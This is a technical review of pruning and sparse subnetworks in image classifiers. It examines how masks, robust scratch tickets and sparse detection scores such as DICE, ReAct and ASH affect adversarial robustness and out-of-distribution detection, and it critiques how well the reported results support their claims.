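HYDRA and HARP train a mask on a robust network and then fine-tune the remaining weights. It takes less compute to train only the mask, on a network that was never robust. Ayle and colleagues did this and claimed that a trained dense network already contains sparse subnetworks that are more robust and better at detection "without any further training". If they are right, adversarial training of the weights might be unnecessary.

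### Edge-popup

Edge-popup began as a way to find accurate subnetworks in networks with random weights. Ayle and colleagues applied it to a ResNet18 that had ordinary training on CIFAR-10:

1. Freeze the weights and give each one a random score.
2. For each batch of images, run the subnetwork made up of the half of the weights with the highest scores.
3. Compute the loss and adjust all the scores, including those of weights currently switched off.
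4. After the last batch, keep the top half for good.

HYDRA's mask search works in much the same way, except that its first scores depend on weight magnitude.

Switching off some of a network's weights can make it more robust even if the remaining weights keep their values. Suppose an output is $1.0a + 0.8b$, a positive output means the right class, and a clean image gives $a = b = 1$. An attack that lowers $a$ by 0.1 and $b$ by 2.5 reduces the output from 1.8 to −0.3, which flips the prediction. Without the weight on $b$, the same attack reduces the output only from 1.0 to 0.9. Ayle and colleagues suggest that dense networks rely on many fragile features like $b$ and that pruning removes some of them.

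### Three objectives

The loss in step 3 determines what kind of subnetwork the search finds. Ayle and colleagues tried three losses. Here $X$ is a clean batch, $Y$ its labels, $f$ the network's predicted probabilities and $H$ the cross-entropy loss.

For robustness, $X'$ is an attacked version of $X$ and the loss is

$$H(f(X), Y) + 6\,\text{KL}\big(f(X), f(X')\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. TRADES uses a loss of the same form to train weights.

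For detection, $X'$ is a batch of OOD images and $U$ gives every class the same probability:

$$H(f(X), Y) + H(f(X'), U)$$

With ten classes, the second term is lowest when the network gives each class a probability of 10%. Minimizing this term directly trains the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the score Ayle and colleagues then used to test detection.

For corrupted images, $X'$ is the clean batch plus Gaussian noise, and the loss is simply $H(f(X'), Y)$.

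The table shows their results at 50% sparsity. CIFAR-10-C is the collection of corrupted test images. The AUROC columns show how well MSP separates each kind of altered or unfamiliar image from normal ones.

| Network | Accuracy, FGSM at 8/255 | AUROC, FGSM | AUROC, house numbers | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C | AUROC, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 19.9% | 79.5% | 90.3% | 66.2% | 68.4% |
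| Attack objective | 72.9% | 53.8% | 77.6% | 68.8% | 57.3% |
| OOD objective | 60.2% | 64.7% | 99.7% | 64.5% | 67.3% |
| Noise objective | 64.4% | 56.7% | 78.0% | 70.0% | 54.5% |

Each objective gave the best result on the measure it targeted, but often gave worse results on others. The attack objective reduced AUROC on attacked images to little better than guessing. This follows from its loss, because a network that gives the same probabilities for clean and attacked images also gives them the same MSP. Matching MSPs do no harm when the prediction is right, but the subnetwork still misclassified 27% of the attacked images.

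The same reasoning doesn't explain why AUROC on house numbers fell by 12 to 13 points under the attack and noise objectives, neither of which uses OOD images. The mask search may have contributed. In Ayle and colleagues' broad comparison, edge-popup was the only method that generally failed to maintain the dense network's AUROC.

### How far the results support the claim

The search trained the mask without further training the weights. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, so choosing which half to keep takes almost 11 million bits of information, or about one yes-or-no decision per weight. The search made these decisions by gradient descent on a loss that, for the attack objective, included attacked images. Training the mask on attacked images is a form of adversarial training, as is learning HARP's scores.

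The dense network in the table had no such training, so comparing it with the subnetworks cannot show what sparsity contributed. A fair test would train the dense network's weights with each of the three losses for the same number of steps. A mask trained only on clean images would be another useful baseline.

FGSM is also too weak an attack to establish the gain. In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021), an adversarially trained dense ResNet18 had a robust accuracy of 50.19% under 20-step PGD and 46.39% under AutoAttack. The 72.9% in Ayle and colleagues' table is far higher, probably because FGSM takes only one step. Ayle and colleagues do not name the attack they used to train the mask. If it was also FGSM, the search may have found a mask that misdirects a single gradient step but offers little protection against PGD.

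The other two objectives give more reason for doubt because they raised accuracy under FGSM by more than 40 points without using any attacked images. Ayle and colleagues note that earlier work had already linked training on OOD data with robustness. But training the mask may instead have changed the scale of the outputs or the shape of the loss in a way that weakens FGSM. Testing the network using PGD with the DLR loss would help to distinguish real robustness from this effect.

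The detection result has a similar gap, since Ayle and colleagues don't say which OOD images they used to train the mask. If these included house numbers, the only OOD test for these subnetworks, leakage could explain the AUROC of 99.7%. The table also leaves out clean accuracy, so readers can't tell whether the gains came with lower accuracy on ordinary images.

### Robust subnetworks in random networks

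Fu and colleagues made the more surprising claim that networks with random weights already contain robust subnetworks, and tested it with stronger attacks. They called the subnetworks they found robust scratch tickets. Unlike Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets, these never have their weights trained.

A large network with random weights can contain a useful subnetwork because there are so many combinations of connections to keep. Suppose four parallel connections carry the same signal to a neuron, with random weights of 0.7, −0.4, 0.2 and −0.9. Keeping the first two gives a combined weight of 0.3, and keeping the last two gives −0.7. Four connections allow 16 combinations, and 20 allow more than a million, so some subset will come close to almost any moderate value that training might have chosen.

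The search uses the adversarial pruning objective from the previous section, with the weights fixed at their random values. On CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues trained the mask for 160 passes through the data, attacking each batch with seven steps of PGD. Each step of the search therefore needs seven gradients for the attack and one for the scores. Adversarial training needs the same number, with the last one used to update the weights, so leaving the weights untrained saves essentially no computation.

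The search worked best with an initialisation that gives all the weights in a layer the same magnitude and a random sign. Magnitude pruning would have no basis for choosing among a layer's weights, so all the useful information is in the mask.

At 80% sparsity, a ResNet18 ticket was about two percentage points below the adversarially trained dense network in both clean accuracy and robust accuracy under PGD. Fu and colleagues also tested tickets with AutoAttack and with Bandits, an attack that does not use the network's gradients. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

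| Sparsity | ResNet18, AutoAttack | ResNet18, Bandits | WideResNet32, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense, adversarially trained) | 46.39% | 66.99% | 49.66% |
| 30% | 42.18% | 60.17% | 44.46% |
| 50% | 42.19% | 64.10% | 48.28% |
| 70% | 45.14% | 65.03% | 48.91% |
| 80% | 42.55% | 65.47% | 46.80% |
| 90% | 45.30% | 63.82% | 43.91% |
| 95% | 45.75% | 61.18% | 48.90% |

These results are much better evidence of robustness than accuracy under FGSM. Bandits was less effective than AutoAttack in every case, so the table shows no sign that the tickets merely hide their gradients. However, accuracy differs by up to five points between neighbouring sparsities, and the WideResNet32 result at 90% sparsity may be a misprint, because it falls by only 0.24 points when the budget rises to 12/255, while every other network in the table loses three to six.

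Tickets also held up well against a kind of attack that the search had not used. Under ℓ2 PGD with a budget of 2.0, robust accuracy was 39.04% for the dense ResNet18 and 42.81% for its 90% sparse ticket. At a budget of 0.5, the two were equal. Fu and colleagues conclude that tickets overfit less to the norm used in training, though they report no ℓ2 results from AutoAttack.

On ImageNet, the size of the random network made a large difference. At a budget of 2/255, a ticket from ResNet101 with 10.6 million weights remaining had 40.65% robust accuracy, while an adversarially trained dense ResNet18 of similar size had 37.09%. A ticket from the smaller ResNet50, with 9.4 million weights, had 35.24%. At 4/255, the ResNet101 ticket's lead shrank to 1.2 points.

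### Searching in ordinarily trained weights

Fu and colleagues also searched networks whose weights were already trained, which makes their paper the most direct test of Ayle and colleagues' claim. They used PGD to both train and test the masks. They found reasonably robust subnetworks in ordinarily trained dense networks, even though the dense networks themselves had robust accuracy close to zero.

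Random weights consistently gave more robust subnetworks than ordinarily trained weights on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adversarially trained weights gave the most robust subnetworks. The gap between random and ordinarily trained weights was wider at perturbation budgets of 12/255 and 16/255.

This supports the claim that robust subnetworks exist in trained networks, but it is evidence against the natural explanation that ordinary training produces robust features and pruning uncovers them. If that were the case, searching trained weights should have worked better than searching random ones. Fu and colleagues measured how much random noise in an image changes the responses of the last convolutional layer. The change was large in the ordinarily trained network, so they suggest that any subnetwork drawn from it starts with more sensitive features.

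### Attempts to reproduce the tickets

Later tests of robust scratch tickets produced much lower and less consistent results. Piras and colleagues included the method in their benchmark, and Piras, Zhao and colleagues ran it again while testing S2AP. The table lists clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, at 90% sparsity. The S2AP column gives results for the original method, without S2AP added.

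| Task and network | Benchmark | S2AP experiments |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 60.92% / 14.31% | 69.32% / 34.42% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 75.81% / 26.99% | 23.36% / 13.17% |
| House numbers, ResNet18 | 79.89% / 34.15% | 83.65% / 44.07% |
| House numbers, VGG16 | 88.74% / 43.99% | 34.21% / 18.78% |

The benchmark's robust accuracy of 14.31% is 31 points below the 45.30% that Fu and colleagues reported for the same type of network, sparsity and attack. Piras and colleagues acknowledge a shortfall of about 15 points and invite researchers to submit the original networks. They don't say which measure the shortfall refers to, but it is closer to the likely gap in clean accuracy than to the gap in robust accuracy. They also list the method as never tested with AutoAttack, overlooking the results in Fu and colleagues' appendix.

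The clean accuracy of 60.92% suggests that the benchmark's search went wrong. If AutoAttack had only exposed overestimated robustness, clean accuracy would have stayed near its original level. The benchmark therefore doesn't refute the original results, and only an independent attack on Fu and colleagues' own masks could do so.

VGG16 did better than ResNet18 in the benchmark but far worse in the S2AP experiments, so neither architecture is unsuitable in itself. The S2AP experiments trained the mask for only 20 passes instead of 160, which may explain some of their failures. Piras, Zhao and colleagues did not try ImageNet because accuracy without fine-tuning is too low after a moderate number of passes. The two sets of tests suggest that the search is sensitive to details of its settings and that one successful run gives little assurance that the next will succeed.

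### Switching between tickets at random

Fu and colleagues built a defence from several of their tickets, drawn at different sparsities from one random network. An attack built on one ticket often failed on another. ResNet18 tickets on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 44% to 48% against attacks built on the same ticket, but 60% to 74% against attacks built on other tickets.

The defence keeps six tickets, with sparsities from 70% to 95%, and picks one at random for each prediction. In the main test, the attacker also picks a ticket at random and attacks it. Robust accuracy under PGD was 63.93%, compared with 50.19% for the dense adversarially trained network, while clean accuracy fell from 81.73% to 77.49%.

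Nearly all of this gain comes from the attacker guessing wrong. The ticket the attacker targets matches the one the model uses one time in six. Accuracy is about 47% when they match and 67% when they don't, so the expected accuracy is $\frac{1}{6} \times 47 + \frac{5}{6} \times 67 \approx 64\%$. But an attacker who knows all six tickets has no reason to target only one.

Fu and colleagues therefore tried two adaptive attacks. Averaging the gradients of all six tickets lowered robust accuracy to 57.59%, and attacking their average prediction lowered it to 59.05%. AutoAttack, which isn't adapted to the switching, had already lowered it to 51.92%. An attack designed against this defence should do at least as well as one that isn't, so the adaptive attacks were too weak to measure the defence's robustness. A version of AutoAttack aimed at all six tickets together would be a better test.

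The defense is also weaker against an attacker who can try the same image repeatedly. If two of the six tickets misclassify an attacked image, the attacker has a one in three chance of success on a single attempt and an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in five. Robust accuracy measured with one prediction per image doesn't account for repeated attempts.

Switching also worked slightly better with tickets from adversarially trained networks. With the same set of sparsities, robust accuracy was 0.84 points higher and clean accuracy was 1.58 points higher, so any protection from switching does not depend on random weights.

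### Where a mask-only search is useful

There is fairly good evidence that robust subnetworks exist in fixed weights, at least for image classifiers of this size. That alone is little reason to use them, because finding one takes an adversarial search and other starting weights usually give better results. In the S2AP experiments, HYDRA's mask for an adversarially trained ResNet18 reached 47.41% robust accuracy at 90% sparsity before any fine-tuning, and HARP's did slightly better. The random network reached 34.42% after a search of the same length. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the dense network first had 100 passes of adversarial training, but someone who already has such a network has little reason to start from random weights.

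The tickets don't make a network faster on ordinary hardware either. Fu and colleagues found reasonable tickets when they removed rows or kernels within filters, but these lost more robustness. They found none when they removed whole channels. Their ResNet101 ticket has about as many weights as a ResNet18, but without special hardware it takes roughly as long to run as a full ResNet101.

The most convincing use of these subnetworks is to reduce storage. A random seed can regenerate the weights, so only the mask needs saving. For a ResNet18 with 11 million weights, the mask takes about 1.4 megabytes at one bit per weight. A trained subnetwork at 90% sparsity needs a mask of similar size plus about 4.5 megabytes for its remaining weights at 32 bits each. One random network can also serve several tasks, with a separate mask for each. Fu and colleagues found that this gave higher robust accuracy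 than drawing masks from a network adversarially trained on a different task, by up to 2.75 points on house numbers. It is worth checking clean accuracy before running an attack, since that check alone would have revealed the problem in the failed VGG16 searches.

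## Using a pruned classifier to flag unfamiliar inputs

Most people who prune a classifier choose the mask for accuracy and keep their existing detection score, and detection usually stays about as good as it was. In the best-documented tests, iterative magnitude pruning raised AUROC by one or two points, while some methods that keep a network sparse throughout training lowered it. A mask trained on out-of-distribution images can change detection much more, but training the mask this way is a form of training for detection.

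### Eight pruning methods with the same score

Ayle and colleagues compared eight pruning methods on CIFAR-10, using maximum softmax probability to detect out-of-distribution images of house numbers (far from CIFAR-10) and images from CIFAR-100 (near it). All the methods except edge-popup generally maintained the dense network's AUROC on both.

The MSP baseline had an AUROC of 90.3% on house numbers and 83.3% on CIFAR-100, so it misranked about one in ten pairs of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the first case and one in six in the second. A pruned network that maintains these figures makes just as many ranking mistakes. This is useful for someone who needs a smaller network, but it doesn't support the claim that sparsity makes networks better anomaly detectors.

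The Brier score gives that claim more support. It is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_k (p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

where $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the correct class of image $i$ and 0 for the others, so lower is better. Pruning during or after training gave a better Brier score than the dense network's up to about 90% sparsity. Beyond that, only magnitude pruning with rewinding did. Ayle and colleagues list this result with the OOD tests but give no formula, and an OOD image has no correct class to compare with.

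The Brier score on ordinary images can improve without any change in detection. Suppose a two-class classifier is right 90% of the time and always 99% confident. Its Brier score is 0.196. Lowering its confidence to 90% improves the score to 0.180, but if its confidence on OOD images falls in the same way, AUROC does not change.

*Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (2024) reports a similar benefit using expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Pruning individual weights reduced this error at every sparsity tested on VGG-19 and ResNet-110. Pruned networks may therefore give better-calibrated probabilities on familiar images.

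For corrupted images, Ayle and colleagues again found that every method except edge-popup roughly maintained AUROC, and that applying SNIP after training improved it at some sparsities. Most methods also maintained AUROC for attacked images. AUROC is an imperfect measure in both cases because it gives a detector a higher score for flagging images that the network still classifies correctly. If pruning makes a network more accurate on blurred images, and therefore more confident, AUROC can fall even though the system has improved.

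The result also varied with the task. On a small digit classifier, pruning noticeably worsened detection of Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters.

### Detection that declines late in training

In *Average of Pruning*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tracked AUROC throughout training. It rose at first, then fell while test accuracy was still improving, and finally fluctuated sharply from one saved version of the network to the next. The last version could therefore be a much worse detector than one saved slightly earlier.

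They explain the decline with a simple model. Each input has a class $y$ of −1 or 1, one special feature $x_1$ and $d$ common features. The special feature averages $y$ for normal inputs and 0 for OOD ones. The common features average $\eta y$ for normal inputs, where $\eta$ is small, and are equally strong in OOD inputs. The best classifier for normal data is

$$f(x) = x_1 + \eta\sum_{i=2}^{d+1} x_i$$

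and $|f(x)|$ serves as the detection score. Each common feature reveals a little about the class, so accuracy keeps rising as the network uses more of them. But they raise the scores of OOD inputs too. With $\eta = 0.01$ and noise of standard deviation 1, the model implies:

| Common features | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 63.5% |
| 10,000 | 92.1% | 66.6% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 61.3% |

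Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern when they widened a WideResNet. Accuracy rose steadily, while AUROC rose and then fell. They propose making the classifier rely less on common features. In the model, cutting the weight on each of 50,000 common features from 0.01 to 0.002 raises AUROC from 61.3% to 72.8% and lowers accuracy to 96.6%. Removing all the common features returns the model to the first row of the table, so too much pruning should lower both accuracy and AUROC.

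For real networks, they used magnitude pruning with rewinding, removing a fifth of the remaining weights in each of nine rounds, which leaves about 13%. Their full method also replaces the final weights with a running average of the weights from late in training, to smooth out fluctuations. The table shows MSP results on CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD sets.

| Network | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
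| ResNet18, dense | 91.63% | 50.00% |
| ResNet18, pruned | 92.94% | 46.19% |
| ResNet18, pruned and averaged | 93.32% | 45.95% |
| WideResNet, dense | 91.24% | 46.21% |
| WideResNet, pruned | 93.43% | 41.55% |
| WideResNet, pruned and averaged | 93.99% | 37.22% |

This is the clearest evidence that pruning can improve detection by itself. The gain for ResNet18 is small but about five times the dense network's standard deviation over five runs. The gain depends on which weights are removed, since random pruning made detection worse. The comparison doesn't include a small dense network, though the width experiment suggests that training a narrower network might also help. On ImageNet, pruning and averaging together raised the AUROC of MSP by only 0.3 to 0.7 points.

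The result can be reconciled with Ayle and colleagues'. An increase from 91.63% to 92.94% is a relative gain of 1.4%, which looks much like "maintained" on a plot of relative AUROC. Ayle and colleagues also trained their ResNet18s for 50 passes through the data, compared with 200 here. If the damage comes late in training, their dense network had less of it for pruning to repair.

### Recovering lost detection with a mask

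In *Unleashing Mask*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) found the same late decline and attributed it to the network memorising atypical images, such as a training picture with a cluttered background. In their main example on CIFAR-10, detection peaked around training pass 60 of 100. Forcing the network to fit the remaining difficult images also made it more confident on OOD images.

Their method tries to undo the memorisation without any OOD data:

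1. Switch off a small random share of the trained network's weights. Atypical images are especially sensitive to this damage, so the network tends to misclassify them first.
2. Record the damaged network's average loss on the training images, $\hat\ell$.
3. Fine-tune the undamaged network to minimise $|\ell - \hat\ell| + \hat\ell$, where $\ell$ is its own loss. When $\ell$ is below the target, training pushes it up, which makes the network forget the images it found hardest to learn.

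A variant called UMAP keeps the weights fixed and trains a second mask towards the same target loss. The table shows both methods with the energy score, $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is usually higher for normal inputs.

| Method | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 92.07% | 42.69% | 76.29% | 78.46% | 74.86% |
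| Fine-tuned weights | 93.73% | 33.29% | 76.22% | 74.05% | 64.55% |
| Trained mask (UMAP) | 93.97% | 30.71% | 75.57% | 72.21% | 74.86% |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the weights without removing any gave more than three quarters of UMAP's reduction in FPR95, so sparsity is not the main cause of the improvement. The mask is useful mainly because it can be taken off. UMAP detects unfamiliar inputs with the masked network and classifies with the original one, so accuracy doesn't change, but each image has to go through both.

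On CIFAR-100, FPR95 improved by six points while AUROC fell slightly, so whether UMAP helped depends on the metric. The gains on CIFAR-10 came mostly from the easier tests. Fine-tuning the weights cut FPR95 on textures from 57.09% to 41.61%. On the near set, CIFAR-100 images, FPR95 stayed at about 54.6% and AUROC fell from 89.01% to 88.30%.

Which weights are removed can also matter far more than how many. *Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) prunes weights according to how sensitive the network is to each one. Removing the most sensitive 1% reduced accuracy by 4.53%, while removing the least sensitive 40% reduced it by 1.07%.

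### Networks that are sparse from the start

*Embracing Unknown Step by Step* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested RigL and SET, two methods that keep a network sparse throughout training while regularly removing some connections and growing others. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the resulting ResNet18s had lower AUROC than densely trained ones. Lei and colleagues argue that missing connections cut off routes that training could have taken to a more reliable network, a problem that pruning a dense network largely avoids.

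Cheng and colleagues' results for RigL suggest the opposite. RigL had an AUROC of 92.4% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10 at sparsities from 60% to 90%, about a point above their dense ResNet18, although its accuracy was up to a point lower. They took most of the pruning settings from another paper, so training differences could account for such a small gap. Anyone using RigL would need to train a dense network with the same recipe to tell whether sparsity has helped or harmed detection.

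Lei and colleagues' remedy adds an extra output for "unknown" and emphasizes training images that the network misclassifies. The network can lower its loss on such an image either by finding the right class or by moving probability to the extra output. The emphasis starts only after an initial period of ordinary training, because emphasizing mistakes too early makes a sparse network learn the easy images less well. Combined with averaging the network's weights from late in training, the remedy improved AUROC by up to 8.4%.

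*Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (2024) claims that dynamic sparse training methods can consistently beat dense training on corrupted images, particularly at sparsities of 10% to 50%. This doesn't show that they are better at flagging unfamiliar inputs, because a network could classify foggy photographs more accurately and still be worse at noticing an object it has never seen.

### When robustness and detection diverge

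In *Robust Tickets Can Transfer Better*, Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) compared subnetworks of adversarially trained networks (robust tickets) with subnetworks of ordinary ones (natural tickets). They trained the dense networks on ImageNet and pruned the smallest weights in rounds, using attacked images for the robust tickets. They then fine-tuned the tickets on a new task. Each pair below gives the natural ticket first.

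| Sparsity | ResNet18: robust accuracy | ResNet18: AUROC | ResNet50: robust accuracy | ResNet50: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27.9% / 55.8% | 89% / 83% | 42.7% / 67.4% | 72% / 80% |
| 59% | 25.7% / 53.9% | 83% / 74% | 40.3% / 65.6% | 74% / 84% |
| 79% | 23.4% / 51.9% | 85% / 73% | 36.3% / 60.6% | 74% / 77% |
| 89% | 19.9% / 47.7% | 80% / 66% | 30.8% / 55.3% | 76% / 78% |

Fu and colleagues write that robust tickets consistently do better at OOD detection, but these figures show this only for ResNet50. On ResNet18, robust tickets gained about 28 points of robust accuracy but lost 6 to 14 points of AUROC. Between 20% and 89% sparsity, the robust ResNet18 ticket lost 8 points of robust accuracy and 17 points of AUROC, so testing only with attacks would have missed the larger drop. The paper doesn't name the OOD images, and the table has no results for the dense networks, so we can't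 tell whether the robust networks were already worse at OOD detection before pruning.

The mask that Ayle and colleagues trained on attacked images had the same trade-off. Adversarial training doesn't require a network to have low confidence on an unfamiliar object, although ResNet50's results show that an adversarially trained network can.

### Recent tests of compressed networks

Much of the newer work examines confidence more generally. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025) reports that common ways of pruning transformers can preserve accuracy while making confidence less reliable. It found that some attention heads, the units that control which parts of an input are combined, are highly specialised for estimating uncertainty, so removing them is particularly harmful.

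They also offer a proof that pruning widens the gap between a network's loss on corrupted data and on clean data. If pruning changes the weights by $\delta$, that gap grows by approximately

$$g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}(H_n - H_t)\,\delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the corrupted loss and $H_n$ and $H_t$ are the second derivatives of the corrupted and clean losses. The proof assumes that neither term is negative, which is most of what it sets out to show. It is also about corrupted inputs, not OOD ones. The measurements are therefore the better reason to check a pruned transformer's confidence.

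Pruning can also damage a network's output without destroying the information in its hidden layers. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) describes a pruned classifier of network traffic that stopped recognising whole classes of intrusion. Simple classifiers fitted to its last hidden layer could still pick out each of those classes, with an AUROC above 90%. Refitting only the final layer brought macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts every class equally, back to 0.526, compared with 0.545 for the dense network. The experiment covered only known classes, so it doesn't show whether refitting improves OOD detection. But MSP and energy both depend on the final layer, so if they fail after pruning, refitting that layer is a reasonable first step and takes little compute.

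A compressed model may flag different inputs from the original even if its AUROC is unchanged. *Compressed models are NOT miniature versions of large models* (2024) compared BERT-large, a language model, with compressed versions by measuring how far each test input lay from the training data inside each model. The models had low agreement on which inputs were OOD, as measured by the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of inputs that both models flag divided by the number that either flags. If two models flag 100 inputs each and share 40, the coefficient is 40/160, or 25%. A team whose procedures depend on which inputs a model flags should therefore recheck individual cases after compressing it.

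### Generative models

A generative model seems well suited to detection because it learns what its training data look like. Glow turns an image $x$ into random noise $z$ through a series of reversible steps, which allows it to compute the image's log-likelihood exactly:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|$$

Models that assign likelihoods to images often give unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than their own training or test images, so flagging low-likelihood images often misses the unfamiliar ones.

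This can happen because likelihood is a density, and the point of highest density need not resemble a typical sample. Suppose a model treats each of an image's 3,072 colour values as an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Foreign images with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 have values closer to the peak, so their average log-likelihood is higher by 0.375 per value, or 1,152 in total. Yet the model would almost never generate such an image. Glow is far more complicated, but it can assign high likelihoods to smooth, simple images for a similar reason.

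Ayle and colleagues pruned 90% of each layer of a trained Glow model. The normal data were clothing images from FashionMNIST, and the unfamiliar data were handwritten digits. The pruned model correctly assigned the digits a lower likelihood than the clothing. Pruning the same total share globally, without fixing the share for each layer, did not have this effect. They suggest that pruning layer by layer creates more bottlenecks, which earlier work had found helpful for detection. Global pruning can leave some layers almost dense, so information may pass through them more freely.

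The improvement did not extend to colour images. Models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs or on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, still failed to separate house numbers correctly from their training images after pruning. Ayle and colleagues don't explain the failure. It may occur because neighbouring pixels have similar colours in faces, objects and house numbers alike, and a model with a tenth of its weights can still use that regularity. The researchers show the results as histograms without AUROC, so even the successful result can't be compared numerically with a classifier's.

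## Detection scores built from sparse weights, activations and weight sensitivity

A detector can keep the whole network for classification and use sparsity only in the detection score, for example by ignoring most of the final layer's weights. On standard tests, such scores reduce detection errors much more than pruning the classifier did. In the most accurate scores, however, most of the gain comes from rescaling activations, and removing activations adds little or does harm. These scores also save no computation, because each needs the full network to run first.

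### DICE: ignoring weights that contribute little

A classifier's output for a class is a sum of contributions from the units in its last hidden layer. Each contribution is the unit's activation times a weight. Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, observed that a foreign input can produce erratic contributions through many units that hardly matter for normal inputs. Their method, directed sparsification, leaves those contributions out:

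1. Run the training images through the network and average each weight's contribution. For class $c$ this gives $v_c = \mathbb{E}_x[w_c \odot h(x)]$, where $w_c$ are the weights for that class and $h(x)$ the activations.
2. Keep the weights with the largest average contributions across all classes and set the rest to zero.
3. For a new input, compute the outputs $z_k$ with this sparse final layer.
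4. Turn the outputs into an energy score, $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, and flag the input if the score is below a threshold.

The energy score is close to the largest output when that output is much larger than the others. For example, outputs of (4, 1, 0) give an energy score of 4.07. Adding 5 to all three raises the energy score to 9.07 but leaves the MSP at 0.94, because the energy score depends on the overall level of the outputs, which softmax discards.

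Suppose five units typically contribute (2.0, 1.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to one class, and a foreign input produces (0.4, 0.3, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7). With all five units, the typical total is 3.8 and the foreign total is 3.1, a gap of 0.7. With only the first two units, the totals are 3.5 and 0.7, and the gap grows to 2.8.

Sun and Li tested DICE with a DenseNet-101 on CIFAR and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. It lowered the average FPR95 of the energy score from 26.55% to 20.83% on CIFAR-10, from 68.45% to 49.72% on CIFAR-100 and from 58.41% to 34.75% on ImageNet. They chose the sparsity using images of random noise, so the test outliers did not influence the choice. However, DICE did not improve detection of every type of outlier. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, FPR95 fell from 40.61% to 25.99% on house numbers but rose from 39.40% to 48.59% on photographs of places.

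Using the sparse layer for classification too would lower ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 points. A system can instead classify with the original final layer and use the sparse layer only for detection, with almost no overhead.

### Why removing weights can help

Sun and Li explain the improvement by a reduction in variance. If the contributions of a foreign input are independent and unit $i$ has variance $\sigma_i^2$, then removing a set of units lowers the variance of the output by

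$$\text{Var}[f] - \text{Var}[f_{\text{DICE}}] = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{removed}} \sigma_i^2$$

In the five-unit example, suppose each unit's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.3 for the top two units and 0.5 for the other three, for both kinds of input. Removing the three lowers the standard deviation of the total from 0.96 to 0.42. If the totals follow bell curves and the gap stays at 0.7, AUROC would rise from 70% to 88%. With a gap of 2.8, AUROC would be almost 100% after the removal.

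In a real network, the units' contributions may be correlated. If two units usually cancel each other, removing one can raise the variance. Sun and Li therefore extended the formula to include covariances, which they measured on images of house numbers with a CIFAR-10 network. Most of the covariances were close to zero, and the variance still fell by 4.6.

The formula is correct under its assumptions, but it applies to any set of removed units. Dropping the top two units in the example also lowers the variance, but it leaves totals of 0.3 for the typical input and 2.4 for the foreign one, which ranks them in the wrong order. Sun and Li confirmed experimentally that the choice of what to remove is decisive. When they kept only the weights with the smallest contributions, FPR95 was 91.87% on CIFAR-10 and 99.70% on CIFAR-100.

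The explanation therefore also has to include the gap between the averages. On CIFAR-100, the gap in the largest output grew by about a fifth, from 6.67 with all the weights to 7.92 at 90% sparsity. This is much less than the fourfold increase in the example.

In a comparison on ImageNet, sparsity achieves little without the right ranking of weights. Each sparse version removes 70% of the final layer's weights and uses the energy score.

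| Weights removed | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.41% | 86.17% |
| Random weights | 76.28% | 76.55% |
| Smallest weights | 52.81% | 87.08% |
| Smallest average contributions (DICE) | 34.75% | 90.77% |

Removing whole units with small weights was worse still, with an AUROC of 49.15%, the same as guessing.

DICE ranks contributions by their signed value, so it removes the weights with the most negative contributions first. Magnitude pruning keeps many of these weights because they are large. At 10% sparsity, FPR95 on ImageNet had already fallen to 40.25%, about three quarters of the full improvement. On CIFAR-10, the result hardly changed between 10% and 90% sparsity. DICE therefore seems to work mainly by removing a small set of harmful weights, and most of the further pruning is optional.

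### ReAct and ASH: changing the activations

A second group of methods changes the activations of the last hidden layer instead of the weights. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (Sun, 2023) presents one such method, ReAct, alongside DICE. ReAct caps abnormally high activations at a fixed limit. Suppose a normal input has activations of (1.2, 1.0, 0.8) and a foreign one has (0.2, 4.0, 0.1). Without a limit, the foreign input has the larger total, 4.3 compared with 3.0. A limit of 1.3 reduces the foreign total to 1.6 and leaves the normal one unchanged.

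ReAct, which does not make anything sparse, lowered FPR95 on ImageNet to 31.43%, slightly better than DICE. Combining the two lowered it to 27.25%. On CIFAR-10, DICE improved on the energy score, but ReAct gave practically no improvement.

Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, removed activations from the other end. Their method, ASH, sets the smallest activations of each input to zero, often 90% of them, and then treats the rest in one of three ways:

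- ASH-P leaves them as they are.
- ASH-B makes them all equal while preserving the original total.
- ASH-S multiplies them by $e^r$, where $r$ is the total activation before removal divided by the total after it.

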